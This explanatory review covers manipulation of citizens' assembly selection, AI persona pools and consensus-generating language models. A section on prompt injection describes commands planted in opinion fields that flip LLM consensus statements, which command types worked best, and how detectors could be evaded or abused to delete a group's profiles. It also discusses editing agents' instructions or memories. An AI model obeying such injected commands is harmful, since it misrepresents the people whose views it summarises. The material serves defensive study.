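Organisers first invite a random sample of the population. Those who accept form the pool and report features such as their age, education or opinion on the issue. An algorithm then draws a panel that satisfies the quotas, which set how many seats go to people with each feature. A volunteer's selection probability is their chance of getting a seat. With *k* seats and *n* volunteers, the average probability is *k*/*n*, but it has to be higher for volunteers from groups that are scarce in the pool relative to their quotas, and lower for those from common groups.

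*Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a ten-seat panel on climate policy. In the population, 20% of people are less concerned about climate change and 80% are more concerned, so the groups get two and eight seats. But less concerned people rarely volunteer, and the pool has only four of them and 96 more concerned people. A more concerned volunteer who tells the truth has a chance of 8 in 96, or about 8%, of being selected. One who claims to be less concerned becomes one of five people competing for two seats, and has a 40% chance. That chance equals the group's survey weight multiplied by the average chance of selection. The group is 20% of the population and now 5% of the pool, so its weight is 4, and the average chance is 10%.

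The example also illustrates the three ways in which Flanigan and colleagues measure manipulation by a coalition of one or more liars:

- **Internal manipulability** is the most that a coalition can raise a member's own chance. The lie above raises it by about 32 percentage points.
- **External manipulability** is the most that it can reduce an outsider's chance. Here the four honest members of the less concerned group drop from 50% to 40%.
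- **Composition manipulability** is the most seats, on average, that it can take from other groups for its own. Here the more concerned group gains 0.4 of a seat.

An attacker who wants to change a policy will care most about the panel's composition. Some gain from false labels is unavoidable, because a skewed pool can produce a representative panel only if people in different groups have different chances of selection. The selection algorithm determines how large that gain can get.

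### Why the fairest rules are easy to exploit

Many assemblies select members using an algorithm called Leximin, which makes the lowest selection probability as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. An alternative, Nash, maximises the product of all the probabilities. Flanigan and colleagues prove that for both rules there are pools of any size in which one person can go from no chance of a seat to a guaranteed seat by lying.

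The proof uses two features with two values each. Half the panel must be urban and half rural, and half must be graduates. The pool has some urban graduates, some rural non-graduates, a great many urban non-graduates and no rural graduates. The quotas require one rural graduate for each urban non-graduate on the panel, so no urban non-graduate can have a seat. If one of them falsely claims to be a rural graduate, any panel that includes the liar has room for one honest urban non-graduate. Leximin gives the honest ones the best chance it can, so it puts the liar on every panel, and Nash does the same. Larger coalitions can lie in the same way to take close to half the seats.

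Both rules mainly raise low probabilities and do little to limit high ones. Flanigan and colleagues therefore suggest keeping everyone's chance close to *k*/*n*. If the rule minimises the largest deviation from that figure, the most a liar can gain shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* as the pool grows, and no rule in the class they study can guarantee a faster rate. Minimising the squared deviations gives a weaker limit, proportional to 1/√*n*.

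These limits depend on the pool containing some combinations of features that are each common, meaning at least a fixed fraction of the pool, and that could fill a valid panel by themselves. The panel then doesn't need any volunteer with a rare combination. In the example, urban graduates and rural non-graduates could fill the panel, so the rule can keep the liar's chance of selection low, but this also leaves the honest urban non-graduates with almost no chance.

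Flanigan and colleagues tested the rules on eight real pools of 161 to 1,727 volunteers, and simulated larger pools by copying the volunteers. Leximin and Nash remained highly manipulable at every size, even when the liar could change only one feature. Under the rules that limit deviations, the gain from lying fell quickly as pools grew, but these rules left at least one person in each of the eight real pools with no chance of being selected. A cruder strategy is to claim the value of each feature that is scarcest in the pool relative to the population, which requires only census figures and a guess about who volunteers. This worked well against Leximin and Nash in most pools, though it backfired for nearly everyone in two of the eight.

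### Goldilocks and MaxEntropy

Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, try to avoid both extremes with a rule called Goldilocks. In its main version it minimises

highest probability / average probability + average probability / lowest probability

so that a very high chance and a very low one both carry a penalty. They prove that if every combination of features in the pool is common enough, a coalition of *c* liars can raise a member's chance by at most the order of √*c*/*n*. Under Leximin and Nash, the gain can be of the order of *c*/*n*. If liars make up 1% of the pool, *c*/*n* stays the same however large the pool gets, while √*c*/*n* shrinks towards zero.

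The proof requires the rarest combination in the pool to have more members than the panel has seats. The eight real pools that Flanigan and colleagues used fell far short of this, since the average combination had fewer than four members and the smallest panel had 20 seats. The case for Goldilocks in practice therefore rests on experiments. In seven of nine real pools, Goldilocks came within 10% of the best achievable values for both the lowest and the highest selection probabilities. When Baharav and Flanigan tested the scarcest-values strategy in two pools, a liar gained far less under Goldilocks than under a close variant of Leximin. In a third pool, the quotas made some people certain of a seat, which no selection rule can prevent. Quotas had this effect in four of the nine pools.

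de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, choose uniformly among all the panels that satisfy the quotas. Their algorithm, MaxEntropy, has the same effect as drawing *k* people at random, checking the quotas, and starting again until a panel passes. They prove that a liar's gain shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, under an assumption much like the one for minimising deviations.

The rate is optimal, but the constant in front of it grows exponentially with the size of the panel. If a panel has 20 seats and each of the common combinations makes up 40% of the pool, the proof gives no useful limit until the pool exceeds about 1.8 billion people. For the rule that minimises the largest deviation, the corresponding proof limits a lone liar's chance to about 1% in a pool of 9,000. MaxEntropy may well resist manipulation in smaller pools, but de Azevedo and Gölz did not test this. They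 compared fairness and diversity on real pools, with these average results for the 47 that all the algorithms could handle:

| Rule | Lowest chance in the pool | Highest chance in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 8.0% | 97.5% |
| Goldilocks | 7.7% | 95.8% |
| MaxEntropy | 3.4% | 90.9% |

In the median pool, the highest chance of getting a seat was 100% under all three rules. Strict quotas on many features seem to make some pool members nearly certain of a seat, whichever rule the organisers use.

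Organisers can also loosen the quotas. Flanigan and colleagues found that dropping the features with the most skewed participation reduced the gain from lying, though Leximin stayed manipulable until very little skew remained. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2025) presents a method, designed for panellists who drop out, that lets organisers set a minimum and a maximum chance of selection for everyone. The tighter these limits are, the further the panel can stray from its quotas. Like trimming, both remedies limit the power of a rare label by giving up some representation of the people who really have it.

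### From volunteers to personas

The arithmetic of scarce places also applies to personas. If a system reserves two of ten places for a group, and five personas in the pool carry that group's label, each has on average a 40% chance of being selected, whether or not its label is true. The Remesh session also recruited participants by quota, so a false label could have helped someone get into the survey before anyone built a persona.

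The worst-case assumptions are more realistic for personas than for human assemblies. The proofs allow liars to know the whole pool, claim any features freely and coordinate perfectly. Organisers of real assemblies told Baharav and Flanigan that people who misreport mostly seem to act alone, and tend to claim marginalised identities that are hard to check. A data supplier or insider who forges personas, however, can see the pool and write all the false records together. Personas also never have to appear in person, where other people might notice that someone claiming to be 70 looks much younger.

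The advice to enlarge the pool applies here only if the added records come from new, honest constituents. In the experiments, the pool grew while the number of liars stayed at one, so the liar's share shrank. Copying an entire pool also copies any forged records in it, which leaves the poisoned share unchanged. Copying only the personas from scarce groups doesn't help either, because five copies of one record are equivalent to giving it a weight of 5.

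An assembly's lottery also usually happens once, so a liar with a 40% chance of selection probably won't be chosen. A persona system may draw a new panel for every question. Over thousands of questions, a persona with a 40% chance contributes to about 40% of the answers, so the attacker no longer depends on luck. A rule that gives some people no chance of selection is also worse for personas than for volunteers, because the constituent goes unheard on every question for as long as the pool and the quotas stay the same, rather than missing one assembly.

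With enough computing power, a system could avoid the lottery by consulting every persona and weighting the answers. Nobody would then be excluded, but the false entrants, with 0.5% of the records, would again hold 2% of the total weight.

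## Altered persona descriptions and instructions

A false label mostly changes how much a persona counts. The rest of the persona's text affects its answers, so an attacker who can edit that text can change the result without altering the survey records or the weights.

### How a profile becomes an answer

In a persona system, a language model receives one continuous text, which usually contains directions (answer as this person would), the profile and the question. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The profile changes these probabilities, so one that mentions a long career in coal mining should make an answer opposing a carbon tax more likely.

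No profile covers every question, so some answers depend on associations that the model learned in training, such as what people of a certain age and region tend to think. A single added detail can therefore affect answers on many subjects that the profile doesn't mention.

The model also has no firm boundary between directions and data. Training makes the model likely to follow the directions and treat the profile as information, but doesn't guarantee it.

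An attacker has three options. They can add biased detail to the profile, for instance by giving a farmer a passion for rewilding. They can change the agent's instructions, perhaps by telling it to give way easily in discussions. Or they can insert text that the model obeys as a command, which can be unrelated to the person the profile describes.

### Details that a language model adds

The best evidence on added detail comes from a study with no attacker. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, created about a million American personas of four types, with progressively more model-written content:

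- **Meta personas** contain only age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data.
- **Objective tabular personas** add measurable facts such as income and occupation, which the model picks from fixed categories.
- **Subjective tabular personas** also include open-ended traits such as political affiliation and leisure preferences.
- **Descriptive personas** are free-form portraits that the model writes from the census facts.

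Li and colleagues sampled 1,000 personas per state and had them vote in the presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and simulated their votes, the meta personas came closest to the real results. As the share of model-written content rose, the simulated electorate moved left, until the Democrat won every state in the 2024 simulation, although the Republican won the actual election. The simulations of 2016 and 2020 drifted similarly, even though those results were presumably in the model's training data.

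To check whether a single model caused the bias, the researchers used six open-source models and ran each one's personas on all the others. They scored each result as 1 − *W*(p̂, p), where *W* measures the distance between the simulated and real vote distributions. In a two-way race, *W* is the difference between the simulated and real vote shares. The bias appeared in all the models. Rewording the prompt to encourage neutral answers made no substantial difference.

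The drift also appeared on topics other than elections. Personas with more model-written content were more likely to prefer an expensive environmentally friendly car to a cheap one, the humanities to science and engineering degrees, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to these questions, so the results show that the persona types differ but not which type is more accurate. They did have human answers to 500 further questions from Pew surveys, and the effect of persona type on those varied by topic.

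The wording of the profiles may be the cause. An automated analysis found that their language became more positive and more subjective as the model wrote more. Words such as "love", "proud" and "community" were common in the descriptive personas, while terms for hardship were absent. No single cheerful biography looks suspicious, so a reader would notice the pattern only by comparing many of them.

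The component that writes the personas is a very efficient target for poisoning the pool, because changing its instructions can affect every persona. An audit of the records would still find no poisoned records.

The study doesn't show how far a deliberate attacker could shift opinion. The drift it found was accidental and always to the left, so pushing opinion to the right might be harder. Its personas also started from four census facts and no opinions, so the model had to invent a great deal. It has less to invent when a persona includes the constituent's own survey answers.

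### How inaccurate personas are without an attacker

To recognise tampering, an auditor needs to know how accurate an untampered pool of personas would be. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) used American records from the World Values Survey. They described each respondent to a model by up to eight characteristics, including age, religion, income and occupation. They then compared the model's answers to 31 questions with the respondent's own, across more than 70,000 pairs of respondent and question, and repeated the test without personas.

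| Model | Exact matches with persona | Exact matches without persona |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 36.6% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.8% | 39.1% |

Random guessing would have matched 27.3% of the answers. The personas made no significant difference overall, but they changed how the errors were distributed across groups. The largest changes tended to occur in groups with few members. Among people who had never had a job, for example, adding the persona reduced Llama-2-13B's matches from 39.2% to 30.6%. Small groups are also the most likely to have high survey weights, which would magnify such errors.

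Both of those models are small, and Llama-2 dates from 2023. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* reports similar trouble with newer models. It tested six, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, on 640 Korean personas. The personas answered eight policy questions from two national surveys, choosing between two positions on each. With GPT-6-sol, the share choosing a given position differed from the survey's by an average of 29 percentage points across demographic groups. The averages for all six models fell between 23 and 31 points.

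The personas also got the differences between groups wrong. In 110 comparisons where the survey showed one group favouring a position more than another, GPT-6-sol's personas matched the direction 49 times, reversed it 51 times and tied ten times. The personas' answers varied too little. On the original questionnaire, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options 46–47% of the time, compared with 4–8% for two real respondents.

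The average gap was 41 points with no persona and 30 with four demographic facts. Adding a full narrative didn't reduce it further, leaving it at 31. The narrative is the longest part of a persona and the hardest to check, so on this evidence, including it adds risk and doesn't improve accuracy.

A direct statement of opinion does have a strong effect. The same researchers built agents from the records of 498 people surveyed for a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. Given only age, sex, province, occupation and party, between 29% and 89% of the agents that took a side chose to resume construction, depending on the model. The real figure was 57%. When the researchers also gave each agent its respondent's actual answer, the final results moved closer to the real ones, mostly because the agents took the side they were given. Personas that include survey answers,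 like those from the Remesh session, should therefore be more accurate, at least on closely related questions. They are also easier to corrupt, since a forger may need to change only one line.

High accuracy for individuals can still leave large errors for groups. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B predict the votes of respondents to the American National Election Studies in 2012, 2016 and 2020. Their profiles included ideology, which is a strong clue to a person's vote, and individual accuracy was close to 85%. They define a group's misrepresentation as

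ε = |θ̂ − θ|

where θ̂ is the share of the group that the model predicts will vote Democratic and θ is the share that reported doing so. In a group of 100, an accuracy of 85% means 15 wrong predictions. If eight are wrong in one direction and seven in the other, ε is one point. If all 15 are wrong in the same direction, it is 15 points. The largest errors in the study reached ten points or more.

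Removing a field from the profile sometimes reduced group errors. Removing gender cut the largest error for a gender group by 42% with Claude and 22% with Llama, and removing education cut Claude's largest error for an education group by 64%. Removing race, however, increased the average group error by over 40%. None of these changes reduced individual accuracy, so an auditor who monitored only that measure would have missed them.

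### Why ordinary error can hide tampering

In the Korean study, 43% of GPT-6-sol's personas favoured stronger environmental penalties over voluntary efforts, compared with 54% of the real public. If an attacker who wanted penalties edited 46 of the 640 personas (about 7%) to switch them to that side, penalties would have a narrow majority. The gap between the personas and the public would shrink from 11 points to about four, so the altered pool would score better on a standard accuracy test.

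Baseline error also changes how many personas an attacker needs to alter. Virtually all the personas preferred flexible working hours to higher parental-leave pay, compared with 61% of the public. Reversing that result would take about 320 altered personas, but only about 70 in a pool that matched the public. Baseline error can therefore make the same pool very hard to manipulate on one question and easy on the next, even though its security hasn't changed.

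Asking each persona several times and taking its most common answer removes random variation, but not the effect of a false line in the profile, which is present in every query. Qi and colleagues found that neither repeated queries nor an added instruction to be fair reduced systematic errors, and in one case the instruction doubled a group's error.

Comparing the pool with an earlier copy of itself works better, if the earlier copy is clean and the model hasn't changed. Even then, some answers will differ. In the Korean study, 16% of the discussion agents' answers changed when the same questions were repeated with no discussion in between. These changes largely cancelled out, so a shift of 46 personas in one direction would probably still show up in the total. But it would be much harder to tell which personas the attacker had edited, because about 100 others would have changed their answers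 too. Identifying the edited ones requires a record of who changed each profile.

### Changing an agent's instructions

In some systems, an agent argues for each persona before the system combines the personas' views. The agent's instructions cover how to argue as well as what to argue for. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), Anthis, Burke and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how much such instructions matter. They used 368 simulated personas and six topics, such as AI and privacy. For each discussion, five agents interviewed their personas and then debated how to divide a budget among four priorities. A separate model, the Policy Writer, redrafted the budget after every round. The researchers started 6,000 discussions and kept 5,947, dropping those in which a model refused to discuss biological research.

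They measured influence by how close the final budget came to the one that the persona had wanted beforehand:

similarity = 100 − ½ × Σ |persona's share − group's share|

The sum runs over the four priorities. If a persona's preferred split is 40/30/20/10 and the group settles on 30/30/20/20, the absolute differences add up to 20 and the similarity is 90.

Anthis and colleagues randomly varied six things for each agent: message length, cooperativeness, how analytically it argued, whether it stated its persona's preferred percentages, its place in the speaking order, and the model behind it. All but the analytical style had a significant effect. Among the five companies' models in the main experiment, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least. The researchers reported effect sizes for a second run of 6,000 discussions, which used only models from Google's Gemini family:

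| Change to the agent | Gain in similarity (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10 more words per message | 0.36 |
| One step less cooperative on a ten-point scale | 0.34 |
| States the persona's preferred percentages | 2.45 |
| Exaggerates those percentages | 2.12 |
| Speaks one place later in each round | 0.44 |
| Uses the most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.28 |

A persona's final budget was only 6.2 points closer to its wishes than the budgets of groups it had no part in, so 6.2 points is roughly the benefit of having an agent in the discussion. By comparison, increasing the message length from 5 words to 100 gains about 3.4 points, and going from fully cooperative to fully uncooperative gains about 3.1. If these effects add up, a fully uncooperative agent that writes 100-word messages and states its percentages has an advantage of about nine points over one with the opposite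 settings. An attacker could therefore gain more by rewriting an agent's instructions than by adding the agent to the discussion.

These changes would be hard to catch. The persona's values stay the same, so it would pass any test of whether it answers as its constituent would. The instructions reached the agents as messages from the people they represented, and a forged message could look identical to a real one. Under an outcome-based definition of faithful representation, like the one Jarrett and colleagues use, the change would be misrepresentation, but applying that definition requires rerunning the discussion with the real instructions.

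Asking the personas whether they approve of the result isn't much of a safeguard either. In a separate experiment, groups of agents drafted rules for swarms of AI agents. When asked how well their own group's policy represented them, the personas gave it an average of 4.65 out of 5, but they also gave 3.97 to a policy from a discussion they took no part in.

Anthis and colleagues set each agent's instructions independently of its persona's opinions. An attacker would instead tell every agent on one side to be forceful and every agent on the other to be brief and agreeable. The experiment didn't test this, and it measured how close each persona got to its own wishes, not whether the group's decision changed. The researchers suggest limiting how often each agent may speak, without fixing the order, but haven't tested this. Making messages equal in length would be another obvious precaution,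 though it would somewhat disadvantage constituents who have more to say.

An attacker might do even better by editing an agent's memory of the discussion. In the nuclear-reactor study, agents saw an argument against their current position, and only its stated source varied. Fewer agents switched sides when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no stated source. When it was presented as the agent's own earlier contribution, 81–93% switched, depending on the model. Inserting one false entry into another agent's transcript may therefore achieve more than planting a persuasive persona in the discussion, although nobody has compared the two directly.

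### Text that the model treats as a command

Prompt injection requires no access to the instructions, because the attacker writes a command into a field meant for data. Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*, tested it on systems that summarise a group's opinions in a consensus statement. They took 301 policy questions beginning with "Should", each with three to six opinions, from the 2023 UK deliberation experiment and kept 62 for testing.

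A classifier labelled each opinion as disagreeing (−1), ambiguous (0) or agreeing (+1), and the average of these labels gave the group's net position. For example, a group with three people against, one unsure and one in favour averages −0.4. The researchers then replaced one opinion with a command, generated a new consensus statement and classified that too. The agreement rate is the share of cases where the new statement fell in the same category as the original. They counted only cases where the original statement had matched the group's net position, so that a model's ordinary mistakes wouldn't count as successful attacks.

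The agreement rate dropped sharply when opinion was evenly balanced. A later version of the study, in Gudiño-Rosero's thesis, extends the tests from three models to seven and covers 35,521 pairs of statements. Commands to support the policy turned 79.2% of ambiguous statements and 58% of disagreeing ones into agreement. Commands to criticise it turned 49.2% of ambiguous statements and 35.3% of agreeing ones into disagreement. Plain orders, and assertions that no consensus was possible, worked better than emotional appeals, invented experts or false statistics. In nearly all the models, commands favouring the positions of right-wing unionist parties also shifted more results than commands favouring those of left-wing pro-independence parties.

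An ordinary opposing view in the same place would also tip a balanced group, so some of the effect on these groups doesn't depend on the command. The attacker also had a large share of the texts, between one in three and one in six. The results are most relevant to systems that select a handful of personas per question, and are weak evidence of what one command would do among hundreds of opinions.

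### Detection, structured opinions and retraining

The researchers also built a defence with three layers. The first is a detector called GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, which reads each opinion and replaces any suspected command with a note that the opinion has been deleted. It caught 99.3% of the commands and flagged no genuine opinions. The second layer converts each opinion into a stance and a short list of reasons, so the original wording never reaches the model that writes the statement. The third uses reinforcement learning to train that model to list every participant's stance and work out the majority before writing.

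The thesis gives the share of statements that changed category under attack, for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Defence | Statements that changed |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detector | 47.7% |
| Detector and structured opinions | 41.6% |
| Detector, structured opinions and retraining | 20.2% |

The detector removed almost every command, yet nearly half the statements still changed. Most of the remaining failures probably came from the model's poor counting, since the untrained models were bad at adding up opinions and teaching one to do so produced the largest improvement. Giving an untrained model a calculator reduced the share of changed statements to 29.6%. If a model counts badly, an ordinary-looking false opinion may be enough to change its summary, and a detector that looks for commands would miss it because it contains none.

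The full defence works best when a group has a clear view. In the version by Gudiño and colleagues, it stopped every attack that tried to push a group against its existing leaning. The results are less favourable in the thesis, which uses a different majority rule. There, 27–29% of statements that originally expressed disagreement became ambiguous under attack. Even without an attack, the defence changed about 15% of statements that contained no command.

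All the attacks used readable text of a few known kinds, with one command per group. Gudiño-Rosero points out that attackers can study any published detector and write commands to evade it. The second layer has a similar weakness, since another language model has to read the untrusted text to summarise it. The retraining also teaches one rule, majority opinion, so a system that combined values in another way would need different training.

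None of these experiments placed a command in a stored persona. A stored command could affect every question for which the system used that persona, whereas a command in a discussion affects one statement. It could also reach, in turn, the model that selects personas, the one that answers as the persona, and the one that writes the final reply. The second layer would also discard the narrative that was supposed to make the persona lifelike, because it reduces the persona to a stance and a few reasons.

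Even a detector that works as designed could help an attacker silence a group. The attacker could insert an obvious command into the profiles of the group's members. If the system deleted flagged profiles, as it does flagged opinions, those constituents would no longer be represented. Removing only the suspect passage would avoid this, if the system can tell where the passage begins and ends.

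## Real constituents who misreport their views

A survey of real people with untampered records can still mislead if respondents misreport their views. Suppose a constituent favours moderately stricter rules for AI companies but expects most others to oppose them. Claiming to want a total ban may pull the result closer to the moderate rules they want. Unlike a false demographic label, which can help someone get selected, a false opinion affects the result when the answers are combined, and some methods of combining them reward it more than others.

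An aggregation rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the others report.

### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that hardly any voting rule is strategyproof. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, no rule for choosing a winner from people's rankings can meet all five of these conditions:

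- **Universal domain:** the rule accepts every possible combination of rankings.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single person always gets their favourite among the options that can win.
- **Range:** at least three options can win.
- **Resoluteness:** the rule always produces exactly one winner.
- **Strategyproofness:** nobody can ever gain by submitting a false ranking.

The encyclopedia uses the Borda count to illustrate the problem. In this version, an option gets four points for each first place, three for each second, two for each third and one for each fourth. Fifteen people rank the options W, X, Y and Z. One ranks them Y, X, Z, W; six rank them X, Z, W, Y; and eight rank them Z, X, Y, W. Z beats X by 52 points to 51. The person who ranked Y first prefers X to Z, and can make X win by submitting the ranking X, Y, W, Z instead. X then gains a point and Z loses one, so X beats Z by 52 to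 51.

This example is relevant to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's choices between pairs of answers. When those people disagree, RLHF implicitly combines their choices using the Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that this can give them a reason to misreport.

Replacing rankings with interviews or survey answers doesn't avoid the problem. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) covers any process that turns people's actions into an outcome without using chance. It proves that only dictatorships and processes with at most two possible outcomes can guarantee that everyone has a best action regardless of what the others do. In a persona system, the actions are the constituents' survey answers.

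Language models usually involve chance, but randomness helps only a little. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, extended the analysis to rules that use lotteries. Conitzer and Walsh explain in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* that a strategyproof rule must be a lottery over rules that either depend on at most one person's vote or allow only two options to win. One example is random dictatorship, which adopts the favourite of a randomly drawn person. A system that let one randomly drawn persona decide each question would work this way, but one that combines the answers of ten personas does not.

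Majority voting between two options is strategyproof, so a yes-or-no vote on a policy gives nobody a reason to lie, though whoever picks the two options gains a lot of power. With three or more options, the theorem proves only that someone could gain from lying in at least one combination of opinions, not that such combinations are common or that the gain is large. If Z had led by ten points in the Borda example, no single voter could have made X win.

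People may also fail to notice or use the opportunity to misreport. To use it, they would need to know roughly what others will say and work out the best lie. For some rules, such as instant runoff voting, finding the best lie can be computationally very hard. But Conitzer and Walsh describe a simple method that works for the Borda count and many other rules. The voter puts the option they want to win first, then fills each lower place with any option that doesn't stop it from winning. A constituent in a persona system would know less than this method requires, since a language model stands between their answers and the result. Even so, they could work out which way to exaggerate from the published results of an earlier round.

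Conitzer and Walsh list several harms of strategic voting, including that nobody can tell afterwards how popular each option really was. This harm is greater for personas, because a false answer stays in the profile. For example, someone who exaggerates their views to influence a climate policy may get a persona that is also too extreme on farming or transport. This risk might deter careful constituents from exaggerating, but it also makes the damage harder to contain when someone does so carelessly.

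### Why exaggeration moves an average but not a median

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three people rate a model's response from 0 to 10. One thinks it deserves a 3 and suspects that the other two will each give it a 6.

| Ratings | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: 3, 6, 6 | 5 | 6 |
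| One exaggerated: 0, 6, 6 | 4 | 6 |

Reporting 0 brings the average closer to the 3 that this person wants, but has no effect on the median.

In a large group, one person has little influence on the average. In a pool of 310, changing one person's 3 to a 0 lowers the average by about 0.01. But many people may have the same reason to exaggerate. Suppose 40 of 100 people want a 3 and 60 want a 6, so the honest average is 4.8. If the 40 all report 0, the average drops to 3.6, further from what the 60 honest people want. If the 60 respond by reporting 10, the average rises to 6, and none of the 100 records contains an honest opinion.

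The median resists this because it depends only on how many people are on each side of it, not on how far away they are. Someone who wants a result lower than the current median is already on the low side, so reporting an even lower number changes nothing, and reporting a number above the median could only raise the result. The same holds in reverse for someone on the high side, and someone exactly at the median already has the result they want.

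This argument requires opinions to be single-peaked. The options must lie on one line, such as a range of tax rates, and each person must have a favourite point and like other options less the further they are from it in either direction. Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that median rules are strategyproof under this condition. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that people may rank the options in any order.

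Not all opinions fit this pattern. Someone might prefer strict safety rules to no rules, and no rules to weak ones, because weak rules impose costs without preventing harm. A system could reject such answers as invalid, but Conitzer and Walsh point out that this would force people with these views to misreport them.

The median also ignores strength of feeling. If 51 people would slightly prefer a 6 and 49 would be badly harmed by anything above 0, the median is still 6. The same insensitivity limits how far forged records can move a median, but in this case it harms 49 real people.

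### Decisions with several parts

Most policies involve several choices at once. The obvious extension is to take a separate median for each choice, which works if the choices are independent. The choices involved in dividing a fixed budget, for example, are not independent.

Suppose three people divide 100 points among privacy, safety and access. Ana wants 40/40/20, Ben wants 60/0/40 and Cleo wants 0/60/40. The median for each item is 40. These add up to 120, so the system scales them down to 33.3 each. If Ana claims to want 50/50/0, the medians become 50, 50 and 40, which scale down to about 35.7/35.7/28.6. That is closer to her real wishes on all three items. Her lie works because the system scales the medians to a fixed total, so raising two of them reduces the third item's share.

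Taking the median on each issue separately can also fail to prevent misreporting when a person's view on one issue depends on the outcome of another. Someone may accept extensive monitoring if there is an independent regulator and oppose it otherwise. Their best answer on monitoring then depends on how others vote on the regulator, so no single answer is always best.

### Strategic feedback in model training

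Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied the same problem in the training of AI models. They assume *k* labellers, who each compare *n* pairs of answers. Each answer has *d* measurable features, φ₁ to φ_d, and each labeller has a weight θ for every feature. The answer's value to that labeller is

θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θ_dφ_d

Labellers usually pick the answer they value more, but they are less consistent when they value the two about equally. A strategic labeller picks a false set of weights and labels every pair as someone with those weights would, much as a constituent might give a persona system a consistent false profile. Labellers care only about what the trained model does, and the system tries to maximise the average value of that behaviour to all labellers.

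Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that labellers can manipulate two existing methods, using examples with two labellers and two possible answers. Answer A has features (½, ½) and answer B has features (¾, 0). Labeller 1 cares only about the first feature and labeller 2 only about the second. Pessimistic Social Welfare, which aims for the highest total value, chooses A, because its total is 1 and B's is ¾. If labeller 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, A's apparent total falls to ½ while B's stays at ¾, so the method chooses B. Labeller 1 then gets ¾ instead of ½, and labeller 2 gets nothing.

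The other method, MaxMin-RLHF, tries to maximize the benefit to whoever benefits least. In this example, labeller 2 gives both features a weight of ½. If both labellers are honest, the method chooses A, which is worth ½ to each of them. If labeller 1 tells the same lie as before, A appears to be worth nothing to labeller 1, so the method switches to B. People can therefore gain under this method by pretending to be the worst off.

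One liar can also do much more damage. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this with an example that works as follows for 11 labellers, if the largest weight the system accepts is 10:

1. Ten honest labellers care only about accuracy, each with a weight of 1. Answer A scores 0.99 on accuracy, so it is worth 9.9 to them in total.
2. Answer B scores nothing on accuracy. It scores 0.1 on a feature that only the eleventh labeller wants, with a weight of 1, and 0.995 on a feature that nobody cares about.
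3. The eleventh labeller claims to care only about that irrelevant feature, with a weight of 10. B's apparent total becomes 9.95, so it wins.

The liar gains 0.1 and the others lose 9.9. The example depends on the ten honest labellers having preferences so weak that one person at the maximum weight can match them all combined. Scaling everyone's weights to the same overall strength would stop this particular attack, but would also treat people who care a great deal the same as people who hardly care.

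### What strategyproofness costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method can do *k* times worse than the best possible policy. Suppose ten people each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and a shared second choice worth nearly 1 to each of them. The second choice has a total value of almost 10, while each favourite has a total of about 1. Random dictatorship always picks someone's favourite, so it achieves about a tenth of the possible value. A rule that reliably found such a compromise would give somebody a reason to lie in some other case, by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to lotteries.

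The proposed method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), avoids this result by assuming that the model can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. It estimates each labeller's feature weights from their labels, and a range of plausible values for each weight. It then takes the median weight for each feature across labellers and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within those ranges. In the example with 11 labellers, the median weight of the irrelevant feature is zero, so the lie fails.

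Independence of features is a strong assumption. It fails under the fixed budget and whenever making an answer more cautious also makes it less informative.

Even with independent features, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in estimating the weights can change a median. The upper bound on a labeller's gain is proportional to √(*d*/*n*), so quadrupling the number of labels per person halves it. The bound also depends on how well the labelled comparisons cover the policies that the model might adopt. The remaining incentive is fairly harmless, since labellers may overstate how strongly they hold a view but have no reason to reverse it.

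The loss in performance has two parts. One, proportional to √(*d*/*k*), comes from using a median instead of an average. The other, proportional to *k*√(*d*/*n*), comes from estimation error. If the number of labellers doubles, keeping the second part constant takes four times as many labels from each labeller, or eight times as many in total. Personas could easily supply that many, but extra labels, like repeated queries, would not correct a persona's systematic errors.

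Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the first part disappears as the number of labellers grows. Their proof relies on the median of a large group approaching its average, which is true if opinions are spread symmetrically but not in general. If 60% of people give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it +10, the median is −1 and the average is +3.4, however many people take part. The method would then suppress a feature that has positive value overall. The paper contains no experiments, so it is unclear how often this would happen with real preferences.

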